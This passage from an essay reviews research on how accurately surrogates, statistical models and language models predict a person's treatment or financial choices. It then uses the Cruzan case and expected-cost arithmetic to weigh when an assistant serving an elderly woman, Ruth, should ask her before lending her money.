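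*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, gives a similar average agreement rate, with a median of 71 percent, but the rates range from 33 to 100 percent. It also includes two studies from the 1990s in which conversation did seem to help. In one, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted better than those who had not. But ordinary family conversations may mostly make people more confident. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that earlier discussions appear only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

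High accuracy can also be weak evidence that surrogates know what patients want. A later study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked patients to choose between two stroke treatments, a clot-dissolving drug and a procedure to remove the clot. Surrogates predicted the choice correctly 87 percent of the time, but they identified only two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure. Always guessing the drug would have been correct in 90.5 percent of cases.

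Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In the stroke study, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. High accuracy could be similarly misleading for Ruth's assistant. If Ruth turns down nearly every request for money, a model that always predicts "no" will almost always be right but will be useless for the one request she might want to grant.

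All these studies score predictions against what people say now. None of them shows how well anyone could predict what the same people would say after a month of reading or a month away from their families. Predicting that is probably harder, because the surrogate has never heard the person answer under those conditions.

### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether someone who didn't know a patient could predict their treatment choices as well as a surrogate. They used opinion surveys to write a simple rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuses it otherwise. They then applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. It was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates.

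Both figures are well above 68 percent, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios. Some scenarios also gave no percentages, so the researchers had to count a word like "unlikely" as below the threshold. Still, the surrogates, who had known the patients for years, did no better than a single rule applied to everybody.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces how this idea became the patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of people what they would want in various medical situations and record characteristics such as their age, religion and education. A statistical model would learn which characteristics are associated with which answers. A doctor could enter an unconscious patient's details and learn, for example, that 80 percent of similar people would refuse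 a breathing machine.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models. One used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted the person's choice more accurately than the person's partner did.

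The best model's accuracy was 70.6 percent, only slightly higher than the 68 percent in the 2006 review. The comparison with partners is more informative, because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. But even the best model mispredicted the answers of about three people in ten to a yes-or-no question.

### A model built from the patient's own words

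A predictor that uses only demographic data gives the same answer for any two people with the same demographics. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this matters. A 26-year-old woman has been in a vegetative state for months, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. Most women her age might not want to be kept on tube feeding, but she could be an exception.

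Earp and his co-authors propose further training an ordinary language model on the patient's emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. Developers could give medical answers more influence than, for example, a shopping history by repeating them more often in training. Doctors could then ask the model what the patient would want, how certain she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

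Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that nobody in the group had finished and tested a detailed prototype by April 2026. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between two cancer treatments that differed in cost, expected survival and side effects on daily life. The choices came from 50 synthetic patients generated from real patients' answers. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 percent accuracy.

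With only five examples, GPT-4's accuracy was 53 percent, hardly better than chance. It rose to 64 percent with ten examples, and more examples added little. The model did best when the two treatments were very different, which is when a doctor would least need its help. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might learn more from the same answers.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant with fifteen participants, who told it what mattered to them and considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. For each scenario, participants first said whether they would want resuscitation, then saw what the assistant recommended for them and why. They said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (87 percent).

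But in nine of those 65 cases, the assistant had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, so it had matched participants' own earlier choices only 56 times, or 75 percent of the time. In those nine cases, the assistant may have reminded people of something important or simply persuaded them. Either way, agreement after seeing a recommendation is a poor measure of how well the assistant had predicted people's choices. Ruth's assistant should therefore write down its prediction without telling her, then compare it with what she says.

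No predictor can be perfect if the person is inconsistent. Earp and colleagues mention a study in which language models built from interviews predicted people's answers about 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If Ruth would repeat her answer to a question about lending only 80 percent of the time, someone who predicted her next answer from her last one would be wrong one time in five. A developer who first measures how consistent she is can tell whether a model is bad at predicting Ruth or whether she hasn't made up her mind.

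Her own writing could also be misleading. Critics of the proposal point out that people present a polished version of themselves online. Ruth's messages to her nephew are probably warm and encouraging, so a model trained on them might predict that she could never refuse him. Where her texts contain nothing relevant, the model might produce an answer that seems specific to her but is only what most people would say.

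*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents the critics' case against the proposal (P4s for short) as a dilemma, which could apply to Ruth. If she has written "never let me lend more than $50,000 to family", the assistant can just read that. If she has never written about lending, her emails about gardening are unlikely to show what she would want.

I think this underestimates the cases in between, where the evidence exists but nobody remembers it. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that finds an email from 1990, in which a man called John says he would never want to be kept alive in the state his friend's father was in after a stroke. John's family can read the email and decide how much it matters. They can use the model to search without having to trust its prediction of what John would want.

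### A correct prediction is not the person's decision

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question in substituted judgment, what the patient would have decided, from the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better prediction helps only with the factual question, so even a predictor that was never wrong would not establish the moral claim.

Some critics of the statistical predictor object that a decision made for someone should use only the considerations she would have used herself. A model might correctly predict that Ruth will refuse the loan by relying on the fact that most women of 78 would, but her age is not her reason for refusing. Training on Ruth's own words partly answers this objection, though a model could still learn from something irrelevant in them, such as how she signs her emails.

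A deeper objection is that the person whose answer is being predicted has not decided anything. *It is not about autonomy* (2025) questions whether a prediction can respect the autonomy of someone who has lost capacity. It also denies that giving people the treatment they prefer is enough to respect their autonomy. Earp et al. (2025) reply that they agree with this second point and know of nobody who seriously argues otherwise.

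They have a good answer to the rest of the objection as it applies to hospitals. Someone else has to decide for an unconscious patient, with or without a predictor. In the 2026 article, the predictor has the fairly narrow role of supplying information, which relatives and doctors would usually consider along with everything else they know. Ignoring good evidence of what the patient wanted would not make the decision any more her own.

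This answer does not help an assistant that could ask Ruth. A pollster who correctly predicted her vote in every election would still have no right to cast it.

People may also care how others reach a decision about them. A patient might want her daughter to decide for her, even knowing that a computer would guess her wishes correctly more often. Earp and colleagues suggest that a personalized model could predict this preference too. That seems reasonable for predicting how much she would want her family involved, but less so for predicting whether she would object to the model itself, since it would be strange to rely on the model because it predicts that she wouldn't mind.

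The simplest way around these objections is to use the prediction while the person can still correct it. Earp and colleagues report that two of their commentators suggested a model could draft an advance directive (written instructions for a time when the person can't decide), which the person would then edit and approve. Ruth's assistant could draft "Pay my usual bills if I'm in hospital, but don't lend anyone money." If the assistant has misjudged her, she can cross out the sentence before it does any harm, and whatever she approves becomes her own instruction.

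### Training on judgments made under better conditions

Developers can sometimes bring about C, or something close to it, and record what people say then, so they don't have to predict what p_C would say. Three projects have tried this.

In their study of shopping chatbots, Liang and colleagues had a simulated shopper compare two purchases after learning how each had turned out. They collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of task.

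The simulation works out the outcome without using what the chatbot told the shopper. A chatbot that promises 8K resolution may make the shopper hopeful, but the promise does not change the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot's words can't influence the simulation's mistakes.

In the test with real people, each decision scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. People who used the chatbot trained on later feedback averaged 0.43. Those who used the one trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had bought nothing.

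This method implements an information condition, since the judge learns how the decision turned out. It doesn't address pressure, and it assumes the shopper was right to want 8K resolution. It would also need changes to handle Ruth's loan, where the outcome depends on luck. If the business has an 80 percent chance of repaying her, a single simulated future will usually make lending look wise and occasionally foolish. Ruth would need to see both outcomes in the right proportion, perhaps as ten simulated futures, two of which end badly.

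*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* reports an attempt to give people a chance to reflect. In its first experiment, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple computer game about picking apples was behaving respectfully. The procedure was as follows:

1. Each person saw a few varied examples and explained what was respectful or disrespectful about them.
2. A language model guessed which features the person was using and suggested others to consider, and the person responded. If their idea of respect had changed, they could go through the examples again.
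3. The system then asked about the example it was least sure of.
4. A language model read the whole conversation and judged new examples on the person's behalf.

The comparison system used people's explanations but had no such dialogue. After adjusting for one answer being more common, its judgments matched the person's own 59 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the reflective system. In a second experiment, in which nine people considered whom a driverless car should save in an accident, the figures were 53 and 65 percent.

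The dialogue took about 16 minutes, so it allowed a modest amount of reflection, and that reflection was not independent of the system. Several participants changed their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions, and they gave the test answers after the dialogue. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the system influencing the answers it later had to predict. In the car experiment, a small conventional model trained on 30 of each person's answers reached 79 percent without any dialogue, though it needed many more examples. If Ruth has already made many similar decisions, her record may be more useful than a conversation about her values.

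In the third project, an older experiment with 6,488 people, Khambatta and co-authors (2023) built one recommender from people's actual preferences and another from their ideal preferences, meaning what they wished they preferred. The recommender based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were willing to pay more for it. This was the closest anyone had come to testing Yudkowsky's condition that we be more the people we wished we were, though the experiment covered only recommendations and Yudkowsky was writing about the future of humanity.

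| Method | People tested | Condition it realizes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after a simulated outcome (Liang and colleagues) | 200 | Knowing how the decision turned out | Pressure; doubts about the goal itself |
| Dialogue before training (*Reflective Verbal Reward Design*) | 21 and 9 | A short period of reflection | Independence from the system; new facts about consequences |
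| Recommendations based on ideals (Khambatta and co-authors) | 6,488 | Acting on the preferences one wishes one had | Checking whether those ideals are well informed or one's own |

The last gap matters for Ruth. If she says she wishes she were a more generous aunt, she might be expressing her own ideal or repeating what her nephew has been telling her all month.

### Cruzan and mistakes that nobody can undo

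Even with a good prediction, we still have to decide how sure someone must be before acting on it. The US Supreme Court considered this in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990). Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash left her in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. The main evidence of her wishes was that she had told a former housemate she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally.

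Missouri's highest court refused because the state required "clear and convincing" evidence of what the patient wanted. This standard is stricter than the usual civil test of "more likely than not" but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Missouri could require it. Wrongly letting Cruzan die would be irreversible, whereas if doctors wrongly kept her alive, somebody might later find new evidence or a new treatment.

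Justice Brennan replied in dissent that a mistake in either direction is irreversible. Nobody can give a patient back the years she spent in a condition she would have hated. But the majority was right that waiting can bring new evidence. In Cruzan's case, former co-workers came forward with memories of other conversations, a Missouri judge allowed the hospital to remove the tube, and she died in December 1990.

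A little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Let q be the probability that the person would endorse an action. Let L be the cost of acting when she would not have endorsed it, and M the cost of failing to act when she would have. Acting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − q)L < qM, which is the same as q > L / (L + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, q only has to be above one half, as in an ordinary civil case. If wrongly acting is nine times as bad, q has to be above 0.9. The majority in *Cruzan* allowed Missouri to treat L as much larger than M, and Brennan thought M was very large too. The formula doesn't determine how large L and M are, but it shows why two people might agree about how likely Nancy Cruzan would have been to refuse the feeding tube and still disagree about what to do.

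The asymmetry is easier to see in Ruth's case, because a delayed loan is much easier to fix than a mistaken one. Suppose wrongly sending the money would do her 100 units of harm and wrongly holding it back would do her 10. Sending it would then be the better choice only if the assistant were more than 91 percent sure it was right, which is far above the 68 percent accuracy of a typical surrogate.

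### Should the assistant ask Ruth or act?

Cruzan could not answer questions, so the choice was between acting and waiting. The assistant can also ask Ruth. Suppose it predicts that she would endorse the loan, and the prediction is right with probability q.

1. If it sends the money without asking, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)L.
2. If it asks first and Ruth's answer is reliable, it avoids the mistake and pays only the cost of asking, which we can call c.
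3. Asking is therefore better whenever c < (1 − q)L.

With q = 0.68 and L = 100, the right-hand side is 0.32 × 100 = 32, so asking is better unless it costs more than 32% as much as wrongly making the loan. If the only harm from a wrong loan is the $120,000, the assistant should ask unless doing so would cost Ruth more than $38,400, which is far more than the price of an afternoon with an accountant.

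| Chance that the predicted yes is right | Asking is better if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Ruth's answer is reliable. If she says yes because her nephew is in the room, asking will not catch the mistake.
- The value of q fits this decision. The 68 percent comes from predictions about medical treatment, so it is only an illustration here, and the assistant would need a record of its own predictions about Ruth and money.
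- The cost of asking includes everything that asking involves, such as Ruth's time, her annoyance and any harm from the delay.
- Acting without asking does no harm if the prediction is right. If it wrongs Ruth to move her money without her permission, the assistant should add that cost to the right-hand side, which makes asking better still.

The assumption about reliability is the most important. Let r be the probability that Ruth's answer matches what she would endorse under the right conditions, and suppose mistaken yeses and mistaken noes are equally likely. Asking now fails to prevent some bad loans and blocks some good ones, so it is better than acting when

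c < r(1 − q)L − (1 − r)qM

With L still at 100 and M at 10, asking is worth up to about 28 units if r is 0.9. If r is only 0.6, because Ruth is tired and her nephew is sitting beside her, asking is still worth about 16. The assistant could reasonably give up the difference, nearly 12 units, to get a better answer, for example by waiting until the morning, explaining the debts and talking to her alone.

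For small purchases, though, it is often better not to ask. If the assistant is 95 percent sure that Ruth would want to send her sister a $12 birthday card, asking is worth at most 60 cents, and she may find the question more annoying than the occasional unwanted card. This assumes she has already allowed the assistant to make small purchases. The assistant can get that permission by asking her once for a spending limit, and her answer could cover hundreds of purchases.
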